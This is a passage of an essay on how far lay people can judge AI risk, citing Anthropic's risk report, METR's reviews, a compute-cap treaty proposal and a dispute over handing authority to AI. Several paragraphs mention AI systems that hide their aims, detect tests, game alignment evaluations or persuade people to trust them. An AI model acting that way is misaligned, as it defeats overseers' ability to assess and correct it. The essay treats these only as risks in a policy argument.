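The public can also look at how companies assess the danger from their own models. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that they had relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, that their review was "relatively lightweight", and that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it. (It made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions.)

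Lay people don't need technical knowledge to see what follows from those terms. Reviewers who read only a company's report can find weak arguments in it, but they will probably miss problems that the company left out.

Gyges (2026) goes further, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

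This is a strong argument that METR cannot do a regulator's job. It gives much less reason to doubt what METR has published, because METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's case. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written about an earlier report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In November, with much more access, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

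Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that people can rely less on trust. Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation of an incident at OpenAI, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says it has no settled methods. A company may report that a model scores well on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on those tests. If the evidence were public, outside scientists could form their own views and tell good evaluators from those that are just friendly to the company. Most lay people would benefit indirectly, by hearing what scientists with no stake in the company made of the evidence.

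### Dividing the question

Waldman (2026), in *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*, asks whether a computer science degree should give someone priority in making AI policy. He thinks it depends on the context, because a technology is also part of a society and no single field covers both. He wants policymakers to hear from labour organisers, community advocates, auditors and people with lay expertise as well as engineers.

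One of his two cases is Cumbria. He writes that farmers warned the scientists about the peculiar soil of the fells, but Wynne's 1992 study does not credit them with this warning. The other is an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The explosion was twice as powerful as any of the scientists had predicted, partly because they had overlooked part of the reaction. Radioactive ash fell on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat that was outside the danger zone and had left port before news of the test came out. Its 23 crew members needed six hours to haul in their gear before they could leave. American doctors said the crew would recover within a month at most, but one crew member died that September.

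Fishermen could have told the planners how long a boat takes to get away and whether its crew would hear a warning at sea. Once they fell ill, their symptoms were evidence against the doctors' forecast. But the fishermen could not have corrected the physicists' account of the reaction. Waldman accepts this and says nobody should set a bomb's danger zone without knowing nuclear physics. His case therefore supports dividing a problem into parts before asking who can help with each, and the same can be done for superintelligence.

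| Part of the question | Kind of science | Who has relevant experience | Lay contribution that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone control such a system? | Golem science, with the core-set still divided | People who train models, test them and try to break them | Setting questions for specialists to answer in public |
| How will companies and states behave? | Reflexive historical science, since the answer depends on what people decide | Employees, regulators, weapons inspectors, diplomats, historians | Checking institutions' records |
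| What do present systems do to users and workers? | Partly everyday experience, partly statistics | Users and workers, along with researchers who can compare groups | Testimony |
| What purposes and what dependence will people accept? | None, though science can inform the answer | Everyone | Setting questions for politicians and companies |
| Should anyone be allowed to build it? | None, though it depends on the other answers | No group has special authority | Consent |

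Careful lay attention could help most in judging the behaviour of companies and states, because promises and records are easier to understand than neural networks. Anthropic's report, for example, disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. People don't need to know how the safeguard works to ask why the company took so long to notice the gap, or to remember it the next time the company says its safeguards are working.

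Insiders can also report what a company or government hides. Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence. It would prohibit training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ computing operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would look for hidden chips partly through whistleblowers and records of electricity use. An electrician who had wired a supposedly empty warehouse might know more than most AI researchers about whether a country was complying.

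Users and workers have much of the relevant experience of how present AI systems affect people. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that today's AI agents can do far more than they can do reliably, which makes a takeover unlikely for now. He worries more that employers will reorganize human work around the agents to make them reliable. A clerk who corrects an AI system's letters would notice this change before an economist would, much as farm workers knew that nobody could follow the official precautions for the herbicide 2,4,5-T.

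Her testimony could not establish how common the problem was, just as the British parents could not learn the rate of autism from their own children. Skorburg reports that Waymo's driverless taxis have had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads, over 270 million miles, a difference that passengers could not detect from their own rides.

### The case against lay judgement on control

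There is a strong case that lay people have almost nothing to add on whether anyone can control a superintelligence. In the earlier cases, they had direct experience of the thing in dispute. Farmers kept sheep, patients took the pills, and Flint's residents drank the water. Nobody has experience with a superintelligence, and years of using a helpful chatbot may give people false confidence. If evhub is right, a model's good behavior today can be weak evidence of how its successors will behave.

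A failure of control might also produce no early signs that an ordinary person could notice. Flint residents could see that their water had turned brown, but an AI system hiding its aims would try to look normal. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own assessment the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities, or detect tests more often, than it believes. The public was also among the worst at predicting how fast AI would improve, and a sufficiently persuasive system might talk people into trusting it.

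I think most of this is right, and testimony from users should count for very little on this part of the question. 

But the argument from experience also weakens the specialists' position, because they have not dealt with a superintelligence either, and many say they don't know how to control one. A lay person can understand that admission and act on it without being able to do the research. One Cumbrian farmer said of the caesium that "we don't know", which was a better judgement than the official forecast.

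Lay people can also ask useful questions that only specialists can answer. Anthropic concludes that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour, and still undetected, is "very unlikely". It gives four supporting arguments, each of which concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they are independent. Suppose that the odds start at even and each argument divides them by three. Four independent arguments bring the odds down to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1 per cent:

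$\frac{1}{1 + 3^4} = \frac{1}{82} \approx 1.2\%$

If all four arguments rest on the same tests, and those tests share a flaw, the four together may be little stronger than one alone, which would leave the probability at 25 per cent. (The numbers are illustrative and are not Anthropic's.) A juror could ask how far the four arguments depend on one another, but only a specialist could find out.

Lay people have the most to contribute on how much risk to accept. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would bring a benefit $B$, that a catastrophe would bring a loss $L$, and that $p$ is the chance of catastrophe. Building it is worth the risk only if $(1-p)B$ is greater than $pL$, which means

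$p < \frac{B}{B + L}$

Somebody who thinks the catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as success would be good should accept a risk of no more than 1 per cent. Amodei's 10 per cent and Hinton's 50 per cent are both far above that limit, so this person doesn't need to know which is closer to the truth. Somebody who thinks the catastrophe would be only four times as bad could accept up to 20 per cent, which lies between the two estimates, and would need the specialists to settle their disagreement. The calculation leaves out the option of waiting, which might reduce the danger but would also delay any cures that AI could find. It is mainly useful for showing that two people who agree about $p$ can still disagree about what to do.

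Scher and colleagues call even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. Most people would probably agree. This is a moral judgement, and training in AI gives nobody special authority to make it. Waldman would also distrust the 10 per cent figure. He argues that putting a number on an uncertainty can make it seem that experts have identified the dangers and can calculate the odds. Where they can't, he prefers precaution, which favours something like the Statement. But his argument also counts against using precise-looking estimates to support it.

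### What "safely and controllably" leaves out

Wynne's objection to official risk assessment also applies to the Statement's wording. "Safely and controllably" limits the scientific question to accidents and disobedience. Even if a superintelligence did exactly what its owner wanted and hurt nobody, people might not want one company to own it or their children to depend on it. The preamble mentions economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity, but the scientific condition covers them only if one reads "safely" very broadly.

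The public condition partly addresses Wynne's concern, since people can withhold their support for any reason. But "buy-in" suggests that somebody else has already designed the technology and now needs the public to accept it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the Statement, remembers colleagues there saying they needed to "sell the public on AGI", meaning AI as capable as a person in every area. Wynne would want the public to help decide what the technology is for before being asked to approve it.

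A dispute in November 2026 concerned this kind of question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

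Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and Anthropic said that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it.

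Scientists could help with only part of this dispute. Proponents of handing over decisions point to self-driving cars, where nearly everyone wants fewer crashes and researchers can count them. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Researchers could not measure the success of that economy in the same way, because people disagree about what deserves a reward. Even if a machine did know best, Estlund's question about what makes it boss would still need an answer.

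Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is sensible but may be hard to maintain. A hospital might let AI choose who gets a bed, a bank who gets a loan and a council who gets a house, and each could describe this as a task. Much of what government does would then have passed to AI without any parliament voting to let it govern. The historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly fears that within 20 years nobody will understand the systems that run finance and politics. People who have tried to appeal against a decision that no official could explain have relevant experience, even if they know no computer science.

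Proposals to limit AI can narrow the issue too. Scher and colleagues would cap the computing used in training, but they admit nobody knows how much computing it would take to produce a particularly dangerous system. They also expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at the cap more capable over time.

Where to set the cap on computing operations is a technical problem that a citizens' assembly could not solve. But someone who thinks AI should never allocate hospital beds cannot express that view as a number of operations. Even if specialists set the cap correctly, that would not settle what would make a system safe enough to build, or who should decide.

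Wynne's objection also has a limit. Any agreement to slow AI down needs something inspectors can measure, and asking what AI is for will not provide it. A cap on computing might also slow many things that people dislike for reasons other than safety. Politicians could ask the public which uses of AI to rule out and ask specialists how to measure whether a company had complied.

### What would count as public consent

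A poll in which 64 per cent of Americans want to wait for scientists is evidence of caution, but it would not be consent if the scientists later agreed, because people would first have to know what they were accepting. Their approval would depend on a technical judgement that most of them could not check, though they could refuse without waiting for it. People may reject superintelligence even if every specialist thinks it safe, just as a villager may vote against a quarry because she likes the valley as it is.

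A reader of thezvi's post objected that no technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the Statement's two conditions. The reader is right to warn that the public might never agree to anything new. But people could change how they used cars and telephones after seeing the effects, and they could not do that with a superintelligence if those who fear a loss of control are right.

It is also unclear which public has to agree. The poll covered only Americans. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement run by a council that would initially consist of the United States and China, though other powerful countries might join later. They defend this membership on the grounds that it reflects where power lies, and a small council could act faster. But only about a fifth of the world's people live in those two countries, and the rest would face the same danger if the council lifted the ban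 too soon.
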